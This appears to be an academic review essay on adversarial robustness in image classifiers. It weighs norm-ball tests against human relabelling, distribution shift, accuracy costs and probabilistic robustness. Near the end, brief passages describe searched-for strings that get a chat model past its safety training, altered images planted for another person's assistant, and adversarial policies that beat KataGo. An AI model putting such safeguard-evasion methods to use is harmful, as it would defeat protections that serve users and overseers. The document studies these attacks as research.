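For an image $x$, let $\varepsilon^*$ be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different correct label. Suppose another image $x_1$ has the same correct label as $x$ but is further than $\varepsilon^*$ from it. If a model is robust at a budget of $\varepsilon^*$ or more, it gives $x$'s label to the nearest image of another class, which is an invariance failure. If the budget is smaller than $\varepsilon^*$, the test doesn't cover $x_1$, so the model may misclassify it and still pass. Choosing a separate budget for each image wouldn't help, because the conflict arises even for a single image.

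Tramèr and colleagues illustrate this with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. Replacing the bird with a pineapple changes the image by an L2 distance of 19, while random noise of the same size leaves an obvious goldfinch. They call the noise imperceptible, but at the usual image size it changes each color value by about 12 steps out of 255, so a careful viewer might see some grain. A model that is robust at an L2 budget of 19 must classify the pineapple as a goldfinch. A model can be robust at a smaller budget and still misclassify the noisy goldfinch.

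This argument is stronger against a budget that is too large, which forces the model to make errors, than against a small one, which only leaves some errors untested. A model that passes at a small budget could still classify the noisy goldfinch correctly for other reasons. So robustness in a norm ball can't be a complete definition of good behaviour, and raising the budget won't make it one.

A distance would avoid this problem if it were aligned with the oracle, meaning that every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image outside it. Tramèr and colleagues prove that building such a distance is as hard as building a perfect classifier. With an aligned distance, we could store one correctly labelled image per class and give each new image the label of the nearest stored one. Alignment guarantees that this label is correct. Conversely, a perfect classifier gives an aligned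 distance, which is 0 between two images with the same label and 1 between any others.

This lemma implies that nobody can have a distance that admits every harmless change and excludes every harmful one without having already solved the classification task. A less than perfect distance can still be useful, because the test only requires that the correct label stay the same within the region the distance marks out around each image. A very small L∞ ball probably meets this requirement for nearly every photograph.

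### Digits that people relabel

Tramèr and colleagues looked for invariance failures on MNIST because it was the only image dataset on which models withstood large perturbations. Their program works without querying any model. For each test digit, it takes training digits of other classes and rotates them by up to 20 degrees, shifts them by up to 6 pixels, slants them by up to 20% and resizes them by up to 50%. These edits should not change which digit an image shows. The program then picks an edited image that is close to the test digit.

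For L0, the program groups the differing pixels into clusters and tries copying each combination of clusters onto the original. An image-generation model then scores how convincing each result is. This refinement halves the number of changed pixels. For L∞, the program blends the original towards the chosen digit as far as the budget allows. The team made 100 images of each type, and one member also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

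Forty people each labelled 100 digits, half of them unaltered. An alteration succeeded if at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new label.

| Alteration | Share of digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| L0, about 26 pixels, by program | 55% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by program | 21% |
| L∞ of 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by program | 37% |
| L∞ of 0.4, by hand | 88% |

At 0.4, a person with an editor succeeded more than twice as often as the program, so the program misses many possible label changes. Its success rates are best read as lower limits.

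These rates limit how well a perfect classifier could score on the standard test, because it would change its answer whenever people do, and the test would count each change as a failure. At a budget of 0.3, the handmade images put the limit at about 74% robust accuracy, with an uncertainty of about 12 points in either direction because there are only 50 images. A network that the team trained by Mądry and colleagues' method scored 92%, which is above that range. A model can score that high only if it sometimes keeps its original answer when people would change theirs.

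The most striking case is a certified network by Zhang and colleagues, which provably keeps its correct answer on 87% of test digits under any L∞ change of up to 0.4. On the program's images at that budget, the network agreed with people 60% of the time according to the introduction of Tramèr and colleagues' paper, or 63% according to the results section. On the handmade images, it agreed with them 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, and it explains the result, because a model that never changes its answer is wrong on every digit that people relabel. People relabelled 37% of the program's images and 88% of the handmade ones.

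A standard network did better on the relabelled images than an adversarially trained one. On the L∞ images, at 0.3, the standard network gave the new label to 33% and the adversarially trained network gave it to none. On the L0 images the figures were 80% and 56%. The standard network still missed the new label on most of the L∞ images, and the sets of relabelled images were small. But the pattern held when the team trained a series of networks at budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the network agreed with people, and even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than one with no adversarial training.

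Adversarial training seems to reduce the kind of invariance that Jacobsen's team found in ImageNet networks. Tramèr and colleagues cite work by Engstrom and colleagues, who found it hard to make two different-looking images produce nearly identical class scores in a robust model. So adversarial training can make a network's scores depend on more of what people see and still make its final answer too stable for images close to a given digit.

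### Why training doesn't prevent it

A network that ignores real differences between digits doesn't lose accuracy on MNIST's ordinary test images, because images like the altered ones never appear in the dataset. Its digits are all centred, upright and almost purely black and white.

A classifier that first turns every pixel above 0.5 white and all others black is very robust to L∞ changes, because a change of 0.4 can't push a black or white pixel across the threshold. But someone can raise the background around an unwanted stroke to 0.4 and lower the stroke itself to 0.6, so that it nearly disappears, and then draw a new stroke at 0.4 on black. A person sees a new digit, but the thresholding restores the original. Jacobsen and colleagues show a 1 and a 4 that become identical after thresholding.

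Tramèr and colleagues call the cause "overly-robust" features. These are the counterpart of the non-robust features that Ilyas and colleagues described. Both kinds predict the label in the dataset without matching human judgement. In Tramèr and colleagues' simplified example, the correct label is the sign of a feature that equals +0.5 or −0.5. A second feature, +1 or −1, nearly always has the same sign as the first in the cleaned-up dataset, but only about half the time outside it. A classifier that uses only the second feature withstands every L∞ change up to 0.99, although changing the first feature by more than 0.5 can reverse the correct answer. Ordinary test accuracy doesn't reveal this flaw because the test images come from the same cleaned-up source.

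Models trained on rotated and shifted digits agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbation budgets still did worse than a standard network.

### A ceiling on CIFAR-10

In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained the model that leads the CIFAR-10 ranking, with 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. They also studied how far that score could rise with more computing power. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training photographs, so they used each of their image generators to produce up to 100 million artificial ones. They adversarially trained networks of eight sizes, with 6 to 316 million weights, on datasets that varied in size and quality.

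From these runs they fitted a scaling law, a formula that predicts the loss from the resources used. For artificial images of ideal quality, one version is

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89}{D^{0.23}}+0.48,$$

where $N$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of training images. With 316 million weights and 100 million images, the first two terms are 0.06 and 0.14, and the loss is 0.68. As $N$ and $D$ grow without limit, both terms vanish and the loss falls to 0.48. The team converts loss into robust accuracy with a straight line fitted to its trained models, $1.2575-0.7496L$. The line gives about 74% for the first case and 90% for the second, which is the predicted plateau. Getting there would take roughly $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

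The plateau is extrapolated a long way from models that scored under 75%. Another of the team's formulas, fitted to runs on all the datasets, leaves a loss of 0.52, which corresponds to 87% on the same line. All the models were from the same family, so a plateau could also reflect the limits of one network design and training method.

To find out whether the images themselves were part of the problem, the team had three people label the 2,629 test images that its best model got wrong under AutoAttack. They rated their confidence in each label as high or low, then did the same for the clean versions. GPT-4 also labelled the attacked images. On average, the people labelled about 64% of the attacked images correctly. If they also labelled the other 7,371 attacked images correctly, their accuracy on the whole test set would be 90.46%.

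The team counted an attacked image as valid if two of the four labellers got it right, or if one did with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, most of the labellers made the same mistake as the network. For example, one attacked image of a horse looks like a dog.

The study used many images but only three observers, all from the research team. They presumably knew what the study was about, and three people are too few to show much about how observers differ. The assumption about the other 7,371 images makes the 90.46% too high if people would have misread any of them. But people also misread more than a tenth of the 2,629 images in their clean versions, so the attack didn't cause all of their errors. The perturbations were also designed to fool the network, and a search for ones that change the correct label might have found more. These limitations make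 the close match between the two estimates of 90% weaker confirmation than it looks. The study still gives good evidence that some changes within 8/255 alter what people see, but settling whether the ceiling is 85%, 90% or 95% would take a larger study.

Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, reports similar label changes at 8/255 on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with a hundred categories. A lecture audience, choosing from a few categories, mostly labelled an altered image of a house as a road and an altered image of the sea as a mountain, as his model did. He says this happens "not infrequently", but his only evidence is those two images.

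Accepting all 727 exclusions removes only 28% of the best model's failures and raises its score from 73.71% to 79.49%. Most of its failures on CIFAR-10 are still genuine, so the test can tell good models from bad ones there, although a perfect score is probably not a sensible goal.

### Whether the ImageNet budget is small enough

A critic could reply that the usual ImageNet budget of 4/255 is far too small for this problem to matter. The goldfinch perturbation has an L2 length of 19, three times the maximum that budget permits. Another of Tramèr and colleagues' examples turns a hermit crab into a strawberry with a perturbation of L2 length 22. They also cite an L∞ perturbation of 16/255, four times the usual budget, that makes a cat look like a shower-curtain print. They say the tradeoff isn't yet apparent on ImageNet because nobody could train models there with more than negligible robustness.

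The objection is strongest for L∞. At 4/255, an attacker can't paint over an object of any size, because each number can change only slightly. Under L2, an attacker can concentrate the change on a small object. If replacing an object changes each number by about 0.3, a perturbation of L2 length 6.1 can repaint a square of roughly 12 by 12 pixels. But at 0.5, the radius usually reported for certified ImageNet models, the attacker couldn't repaint even one pixel by that much.

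Changed labels probably explain few of the current failures on ImageNet, but CIFAR-10 gives a reason for caution. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues could cite label changes on CIFAR-10 only at 25/255 and 32/255, about three and four times the usual budget of 8/255, so changed labels would have seemed just as unlikely to explain failures there. Four years later, Bartoldson and colleagues attacked a much more robust model and found hundreds of apparently invalid images at 8/255. This makes sense because meaningless noise is enough to fool a fragile model, while an attack on a robust one may have to change features that people also use to classify the image. As ImageNet models improve, similar images may appear at 4/255.

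### Checking that the label survives

Some recent studies no longer assume that a perturbation leaves the correct label unchanged. *SCOOTER* (Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues, 2025) defines an adversarial example for attacks without a norm limit, such as recolouring an object, by three conditions. The label people most often give the image must stay the same, the model's answer must differ from that label, and people must rate the altered image as hardly more modified than the original. The paper's experiment with 346 participants mainly tested the third condition, and all six attacks failed it.

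People often notice norm-bounded perturbations too. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people spotted perturbed images more than 80% of the time at 8/255, far more often than the correct label seems to change at that budget. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) tested directly whether people could still label images covered by plainly visible geometric masks. They chose the correct category out of ten more than 93% of the time at every opacity, with 25 images per level. The accuracy of several models often fell sharply even at the lightest masking, and these are real failures because people could still identify the images.

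Attacks on language systems have the same problem, because rewording a text can change its meaning. *EST-PRM* (2026) attacks models that grade the steps of a written solution. Three annotators checked a sample of 500 solutions without knowing which attack had produced each one. The team removed invalid cases, leaving 4,687 of 5,000. *LLM-Based Adversarial Persuasion Attacks on Fact-Checking Systems* (2026) rewrites claims in persuasive language. It kept only the 15 of 23 techniques that preserved the correct verdict in more than 80% of cases. About one in ten claims rewritten with those techniques still failed the check, mostly because the verdict had become unclear rather than reversed.

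These filters can only make the model look better, because they remove cases in which it changed its answer for a good reason. They don't catch invariance failures, in which the model keeps its answer when it should change it, because nobody inspects the cases where the answer stayed the same. Bartoldson and colleagues' labellers, for instance, never saw the 7,371 attacked images that were counted as correctly classified. Finding invariance failures takes a separate search for images that people would relabel, like the one on MNIST, and people have to confirm each result.

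Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, searches for changes that leave the model's answer the same, but sets a minimum size for them instead of a maximum. His program alters a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 length of up to about 16 while the model keeps its original answer at nearly 100% confidence. The resulting images look like coloured noise, and most fall outside Tramèr and colleagues' definition because an unrecognisable image has no new correct label. Adversarial training didn't reduce the attack's success. The evidence about people is limited to a pilot with five participants and tests that used other networks in place of human viewers. One of those networks still recognised 48.5% of the altered images, compared with about 15% after random noise of the same length, so the altered images had kept more of their original content than their appearance suggests.

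## What worst-case robustness is taken to prove

Suppose every altered image keeps its correct label, so that a robust accuracy of 70% means what it appears to mean. The score then describes how a model treats the test images and their near neighbours. People who cite such scores usually want to know whether they can also trust the model on inputs that nobody has tested. Getting from the score to that conclusion takes an argument with four steps:

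1. The model keeps its correct answer under every change inside the norm ball.
2. The changes inside the ball stand for the changes that matter in use.
3. A model that stays correct under those changes relies on the right features, such as the shape of a dog and not the lawn behind it.
4. A model that relies on the right features also behaves well on inputs far from the test images.

Attacks and certificates give evidence only about the model's behaviour inside the perturbation ball. A model could withstand every change that small and still misread a photograph taken in fog. It could also be robust inside the ball while recognising boats by the water around them.

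### Necessary or sufficient

Defenders of the test usually make a weaker claim. Carlini and colleagues accept that robustness in an Lp norm doesn't imply robustness to more realistic threats, but they think a model that isn't robust in an Lp norm will almost certainly not be robust to those threats either. On this view, Lp robustness is necessary but not sufficient for trusting a model, so passing the test only removes one reason for distrust.

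Passing a test can still be evidence that a model is trustworthy. The strength of that evidence depends on how often untrustworthy models pass. If trustworthy models always pass and one in ten untrustworthy models does, a pass multiplies the odds that a model is trustworthy by ten. If half of the untrustworthy models pass, it only doubles those odds.

Adversarial training probably makes passing a robustness test less informative, because it trains a model on what the test measures. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, by Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, describes how this happened. Goodfellow and his co-authors intended small perturbations as a toy problem, hoping that its solution would carry over to other problems. The best solutions optimised the metric directly, and they don't seem to carry over.

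### The case for the test

Mangal and colleagues call resistance to norm-bounded attacks a minimal requirement for using a model where security matters. An attacker who can make any change to an input can also make small ones, so a model that small changes can fool isn't safe from that attacker. They add that larger models and datasets haven't solved the problem. Adversarial examples are, almost by design, images that ordinary data collection never produces, so it isn't clear why more ordinary data would help.

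Mangal and colleagues explain their argument about conceptual soundness with two imaginary models that both correctly label a photograph of a dog with a tennis ball. One model relies on the dog, while the other relies on the ball, because balls and dogs often appear together in its training photographs, so it also labels a cat with a tennis ball as a dog. They argue that an adversarial perturbation exposes the same kind of fault. The perturbation means nothing to a person but changes the model's answer, so the model must be using something that no person would accept as a reason.

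This is a good argument about models that fail. It holds even if the perturbation contains patterns that do predict the label, as Ilyas and colleagues found, since people wouldn't accept those patterns as reasons either. But it gives little reason to think that a model that passes is conceptually sound. The model that looks for the tennis ball could be very robust, because the ball is large and bright and a change of 8/255 per pixel can't erase it.

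Mangal and colleagues also suggest that making a vision model more robust can make the whole system safer, for example a vehicle that steers by camera. They observe that engineers can prove stronger safety guarantees for such systems when the vision model is more accurate, and that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are locally robust. But the second observation compares the same model's accuracy on different inputs. It supports designing a system to act cautiously when a robustness check fails, but it doesn't show that making a model more robust makes it more accurate, and adversarial training usually reduces accuracy.

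Their clearest result is a theorem about how far a certificate reaches. Let $D$ be the distribution of ordinary inputs, and let an adversary move each input by up to ε in any way, which produces a new distribution $D'$. Assume that inputs with different correct labels lie at least 2ε apart, and that the correct label never changes within ε of an input. Then

$$\text{accuracy on } D' \;\ge\; \text{certified accuracy on } D.$$

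A worst-case robustness guarantee covers every shift that moves no input further than ε, including shifts nobody foresaw. But most shifts move images much further. Even sliding an image sideways by one pixel can change some pixel values by far more than 8/255, and a second photograph of the same dog from another angle usually differs even more.

### The case against it

Gilmer and colleagues ask what a real attacker may do, and sort attackers by the limits they face:

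| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change nobody can detect next to the original | No compelling case found |
| Keep the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| Produce something that looks or sounds normal | Hiding a command to a voice assistant in an advertisement |
| Deliver some content, in any form | Spam, malware |
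| Nothing in particular | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Gilmer and colleagues found that well over fifty papers on defences use the same rules, under which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input and may change it only within a norm ball. Some real attacks don't fit these rules. People watching a pirated match are on the attacker's side and will put up with cropping or a large border. A spammer writes a message from scratch, so there is no original to measure a distance from.

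Papers often justify these rules with the example of an attacker who alters a stop sign to make self-driving cars crash. Gilmer and colleagues point out that such an attacker could knock the sign over, cover it with a bag or hang another sign in front of it. All three are easier than computing a subtle perturbation, and they work in any light and from any angle. Designers have to handle missing signs anyway, since signs blow over in the wind. Carlini and colleagues add that few people would have a financial motive for this attack.

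The argument also weakens the claim that norm-ball robustness is necessary. An attacker using a sticker or a printed sign cannot change every pixel at will, so a model could fail badly inside the norm ball and still withstand everything that attacker can do. Robustness inside the ball is therefore a minimum requirement only where attackers can control the exact input, as when they upload an image file.

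Since 2018, at least one plausible attack that requires near-invisible changes has appeared. In the ballot attack that Kamal and colleagues studied, the voter must not notice the printed noise. The voter has no clean copy of the ballot to compare it with, so the noise only has to look normal. This limit is looser than complete invisibility but close to the usual rules for adversarial examples.

Gilmer and colleagues also propose a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes that the model misclassifies an ordinary input. Defences that lower clean accuracy make this attack more effective. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, a standard model misclassifies 5.2% of unaltered images and Mądry and colleagues' defended model misclassifies 12.9%, so the attack works about two and a half times as often against the defended model.

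Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees with this part in a section of his own. He thinks the number of errors matters less for security than whether an attacker can easily find them, repeat them and reuse them against other models. The fast gradient sign method finds errors at single points that random sampling would never hit, and an attacker can exploit them every time. His position seems right for a determined attacker with access to the model, while the test set attack fairly represents the many people who have neither skill nor access. For example, Gilmer and colleagues collected tweets by users who had fooled a hot-dog recognition app with objects such as a granola bar and a traffic cone.

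### Changes outside the ball

MNIST provides the clearest evidence on whether robustness to changes inside the L∞ ball extends to other changes. Gilmer and colleagues note that nobody had broken Mądry and colleagues' network within its L∞ budget of 0.3, despite many attempts. They tried a different attack, which left every pixel within two steps of a bright stroke unchanged and altered the rest of the background freely. The digits stayed legible, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%.

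A cruder attack drew a straight line across the image at a random angle. It used no knowledge of the network's weights, design or training data, and half the time it caused an error within six tries. The background changes were so large in every Lp norm that a ball of that size would contain digits of other classes. A perturbation budget large enough to cover them would therefore also require the network to misclassify those digits.

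The evidence on photographs is more mixed. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* noted that models hardened against L∞ changes still fail on small shifts and rotations. Mangal and colleagues cite two studies in which better Lp robustness came with better robustness to other kinds of change. These findings are compatible because a model can improve against a new attack and still fail under it most of the time, so a buyer who needs protection against rotations should test the model on them.

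Robustness on training images carries over only in part to new images, even ones from the same source. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 training methods across 229 models. In its main CIFAR-10 example, a network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method had a robust accuracy 25 percentage points higher on its training images than on test images.

### New photographs

*On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) treats adversarial robustness as separate from robustness to distribution shifts, which are differences between the training data and the data a model is later used on. Its examples of such shifts include new backgrounds and a switch from photographs to sketches.

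Taori, Dave and colleagues ran the largest early test of whether the two properties go together in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020). They evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions. The natural shifts used only unmodified images, such as those in ImageNetV2, a second test set that another team collected in the same way as the original. People score about equally well on both sets, so a model that relied on the same features as people should show little or no drop. Every standard model did worse on ImageNetV2.

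Accuracy on the old test set predicts accuracy on the new one almost perfectly, which complicates the comparison. A model that scores 90% and then 76% has a higher final score than one that scores 80% and then 75%, but it has lost far more. The team therefore fitted a curve β to the 78 standard models, giving the accuracy on shifted images that one would expect from a model's ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is what a model achieves beyond that:

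$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)),$$

where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and $\mathrm{acc}_2$ accuracy on the shifted one. A model can score well on ρ while being worse on both sets, so they also report relative robustness, the plain change in $\mathrm{acc}_2$ compared with the same model without the special training.

Among the non-standard models, the correlation between robustness to Lp attacks and effective robustness on ImageNetV2 was −0.05. For robustness to image corruptions such as blur, noise and simulated snow, it was 0.24. Neither kind of robustness is a useful guide to how well a model will perform on a new set of photographs. The attacks were weak by current standards, with L∞ budgets of at most 2/255, and the models date from 2020 or earlier. Today's robust models are much stronger, so the study would be worth repeating with them.

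Adversarially trained models did better than expected on two kinds of shift:

| Shift | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Worst of neighbouring video frames, first dataset (average) | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| Worst of neighbouring video frames, second dataset (average) | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |
| Paintings, sculptures and other renditions (best model) | +22.7 points | +5.7 points |

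The video tests take a frame and about twenty frames around it, and score the model on its worst answer. These frames look nearly alike, so the test resembles a norm-ball test with natural changes, and adversarial training helps, as expected. However, the adversarially trained models started from a lower accuracy, and on average they still got more of the worst frames wrong than the standard models. The result for paintings and sculptures is more encouraging because their pixels differ greatly from those of any photograph, but it comes from only the best model and one of many shifts.

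Training on much more varied data was the only method that helped on several natural shifts, and the gains were small. In the best case, it reduced the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 from 8.6 to 7.5 points.

Later work suggests that robustness to one type of shift doesn't establish robustness to others either. *Robustness May be More Brittle than We Think* (2023) finds that a model's advantage at one strength of a shift may disappear when the same shift becomes only slightly stronger. CLIP models, though trained on very large collections of images and text, lost a disproportionate amount of accuracy under mild shifts of a kind they had rarely seen in training. These findings count against every narrow test of robustness, including tests that use natural images.

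### Stable reliance on the wrong feature

The tennis-ball model was imaginary, but *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* (2022) reports something similar in real networks. It tested twenty adversarially trained models on five datasets that help separate an object from its background. These models relied on backgrounds more than standard models did.

The paper's theory concerns spurious features, which predict the label in the training data without being part of the object. In its setting, adversarial training with L1 or L2 budgets makes a model rely more on these features. With L∞ budgets, this happens only when the spurious feature has a larger scale than the core feature.

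Suppose a bird's beak changes one measurement by 0.02 and the water behind it changes another by 0.3. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.03 can reverse the first change but barely affects the second. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to rely on the water, because its effect is much larger than the attacker's budget. If the next photograph shows a seabird on land, the robust network is more likely than a standard one to misclassify it.

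The same paper finds that spurious correlations can improve adversarial robustness when they also hold in the test data. A model can then have higher robust accuracy because it uses the wrong features. This is the most direct evidence against treating a high score as a sign of conceptual soundness, although it doesn't show that most of a robust model's features are wrong.

### Features that help with new tasks

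Transfer learning gives the best evidence on the other side. Engineers often train a network on ImageNet and then adapt it to a task with less data. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, compared standard and adversarially trained networks as starting points for twelve such tasks. They tested two ways of adapting the networks: training only a linear classifier on the last layer of features, and retraining the whole network.

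| New task | Fixed features: standard | Fixed features: robust | Retrained: standard | Retrained: robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 60.1% | 81.2% | 86.2% | 89.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.3% | 95.5% | 97.7% | 98.7% |
| Aircraft models | 38.5% | 44.2% | 86.2% | 86.3% |
| Flowers | 91.8% | 92.1% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

Across all twelve tasks, the robust networks were ahead by an average of 5.2 points with fixed features and 0.8 points after retraining. They did better even though they were less accurate on ImageNet itself, where accuracy usually predicts how well a network transfers. Among robust networks trained with the same high budget, the more accurate ones transferred better, as is true of standard networks. Accuracy and robustness therefore seem to contribute separately to transfer.

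The team links the result to an earlier hypothesis that training a network to ignore what people ignore makes its features more like theirs. The results are consistent with that idea, but the best L2 budget varied widely: 3 for CIFAR-10, 1 for CIFAR-100, and about ten times smaller for most other tasks. The team suggests that tasks with fine distinctions suffer when a network ignores small differences. If a single faint pixel separates two classes, a network that ignores changes of that size can't tell them apart. CIFAR images are also tiny, and enlarging them to ImageNet size spreads each difference over many pixels. When the team first shrank the images of all twelve tasks to CIFAR size, the accuracy curves became much more alike.

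The large gains on CIFAR may therefore partly reflect image size. The experiment also lets the network learn from labelled examples of the new task, whereas a deployed model must handle unfamiliar inputs without them. A feature can also be reusable without being the right one for the original task: representing water well helps a network recognise scenes, but water may still be the wrong feature for identifying seabirds.

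### The cost in clean accuracy

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues argued that robust models unavoidably lose some clean accuracy, which would matter a great deal to anyone who treats robustness as a condition for trust. Their argument uses the two-class problem from the discussion of robustness curves, in which one feature is right 90% of the time and many noisy features have averages shifted by 0.1 towards the correct class. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.2 can change every shift from +0.1 to −0.1.

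After the attack, an input from class A with an intact reliable feature looks exactly like an ordinary input from class B whose reliable feature happens to be wrong. No classifier can label both correctly. The ordinary inputs of this kind make up 10% of the data. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on at most 1% of the data, so it gets at most a tenth of them wrong, and it can be right about at most a tenth of their attacked lookalikes. In general, with a reliable feature that is correct with probability $p$ (at least one half) and a clean error rate of δ,

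$$\text{robust accuracy}\;\le\;\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta .$$

In this problem, a classifier with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 9% accuracy under attack. A classifier that uses only the reliable feature gets 90% with or without the attack.

The argument holds only if the two classes overlap once the attacker has changed the images as much as the budget allows. Yang and colleagues (2020) replied that classes in standard image datasets don't overlap in this way, and Mangal and colleagues build on their result. If images with different labels always lie at least 2ε apart, an image moved by less than ε is still closer to its original than to any image of another class. A rule that copies the label of the nearest possible image is therefore both accurate and robust.

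Both arguments are valid, and they concern different questions. The reply shows that an accurate and robust classifier exists, but its rule requires a labelled copy of every image that could ever occur. Nobody has that, and the nearest *training* image is a poor guide to what a new photograph shows. The separation also holds between images in the dataset, so it doesn't conflict with the altered digits that people relabelled. The loss may therefore be avoidable in principle, but engineers may still be unable to avoid it with the data and methods they have.

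Bunzel measured the actual loss in July 2026 by comparing all 186 adversarially trained models on RobustBench with standard models. The middle column below compares them with the best standard model on record, and the last column includes only robust models whose exact network design also has a score under standard training.

| Dataset and budget | Average gap to the best standard model | Average gap to the same design |
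|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | −7.7 points | −4.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, L∞ of 8/255 | −12.0 points | −7.9 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ of 4/255 | −17.9 points | −8.5 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ of 8/255 | −29.5 points | −14.0 points |

The same-design column gives the better estimate of how much adversarial training lowers clean accuracy, because the best standard models often use different designs and more data. However, the standard scores come from published papers and model libraries with different training recipes, the CIFAR-100 figure is based on ten models, and the averages include old models. On ImageNet, the mean clean accuracy of new robust models rose from 62.6% in 2019 to 77.4% in 2024, which suggests that at least part of the early loss was avoidable.

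Whether the cost is worth paying depends on how often attackers turn up. Goodfellow proposes choosing a model for the mixture of ordinary and attacked inputs that it will actually meet. If $a$ is the clean accuracy that the robust model gives up and $b$ the robust accuracy that it gains, it makes fewer errors overall when the share of attacked inputs is above

$$\frac{a}{a+b}.$$

Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 model is worth using instead of RobustBench's standard model if attackers supply more than 15% of the inputs. For the 2024 leader, the threshold is only 1.5%. It rises to 7% when the leader is compared with the best standard model in Bunzel's data, assuming the standard model fails completely under attack. The same calculation on ImageNet gives a threshold of 16% for the model that Bunzel ranks as most robust.

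These thresholds count all errors as equally bad and assume that attackers stay within the tested budget. Errors on attacked inputs may matter far more to a bank or the operator of a content filter, which would lower the threshold. The threshold would be higher if attackers could make larger changes than the budget allows.

### When the worst case is the right case

If nobody is attacking the system, an average may be more useful than a minimum. Probabilistic robustness replaces the worst perturbation with a random one. For an image $x$ with label $y$ it is

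$$\Pr_{\delta}\big[F(x+\delta)=y\big],$$

where δ comes from a stated distribution, such as uniform noise of up to γ at every pixel. The two measures can disagree completely, as the main CIFAR-10 experiment by Zhang and colleagues shows. All three networks have the same design, and the noise columns count only images that the network classified correctly before anyone added noise.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under AutoAttack | Random noise, γ = 0.03 | Random noise, γ = 0.12 |
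|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 0.0% | 97.6% | 47.1% |
| With random noise | 94.2% | 0.0% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Adversarial | 83.8% | 46.3% | 99.6% | 94.9% |

At a noise level of 0.03, which is about the usual perturbation budget of 8/255, the standard network almost never fails under random noise but always fails under attack. Zhang and colleagues conclude that adversarial training improves probabilistic robustness "for free", and cautiously suggest there may be little practical need for methods that target random noise directly.

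The way they count makes this conclusion look stronger than it is. A user cares about all the images, including those that the network misclassifies to begin with. Multiplying clean accuracy by the noise score gives the approximate share of all images that a network still gets right:

| Training | γ = 0.03 | γ = 0.08 | γ = 0.10 | γ = 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 93% | 72% | 58% | 45% |
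| With random noise | 93% | 86% | 78% | 66% |
| Adversarial | 84% | 82% | 81% | 80% |

Under light noise, the adversarially trained network makes more than twice as many mistakes as the other two. It makes the fewest mistakes only when the noise is about three times the usual budget. For a camera with mild sensor noise and no attacker, simple training with noise is the better choice, and it is also about ten times faster.

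The worst case is clearly the right measure when someone is searching for failures, because a one-in-a-billion failure is as useful as any other to an attacker who can compute where it is. The worst case can also matter without an attacker if a system processes enough inputs. A camera that takes 30 images a second produces a billion in about a year, and a fault that rare could still be fatal. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason for adversarial testing, since a model that a capable adversary can't defeat is unlikely to fail by chance.

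The argument that worst-case robustness protects against bad luck applies only to bad luck that the adversary could have caused. A model that passes a test with pixel changes of up to 8/255 is well protected against unforeseen pixel noise of that size, but the test provides little evidence about how the model handles fog, glare or an unusual camera angle. Probabilistic tests can include fog and glare, but someone has to specify how often each occurs, and the result is only as reliable as that estimate.

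### Text, mixed inputs and Go

The norm ball depends on inputs that can change by small amounts, and text has no agreed equivalent of a small change. Inserting "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning, while rewriting every word may preserve it, so the number of changed words is a bad measure of whether the right answer has changed. Attackers also do not need to stay close to an original input. Mangal and colleagues describe attacks in which a program searches for a meaningless string that, when added to a request, leads a chat model to give an answer its safety training should have prevented. The string is plainly visible, and the attack counts as a failure because the answer is harmful, regardless of the distance between inputs.

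Vision-language models answer questions about images, so researchers can apply the usual perturbation budgets to the pixels, as Khanmohammadi and colleagues did. Their attack targeted the model's confidence rather than its answers, so a test that checked only answers would have missed it. Whether the budget matters for security depends on who supplies the image. A user trying to get round a model's restrictions can upload any picture and doesn't need to hide the changes, but a third party who plants an altered picture for someone else's assistant to read has a reason to hide them.

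Go programs show that a search for worst cases can work without any norm. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human professional. The opponent won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings. It wins by steering the game into unusual positions in which KataGo makes serious blunders, but human amateurs can beat it. The same style of play worked against other strong programs, and a skilled human player learned to use it without a computer's help.

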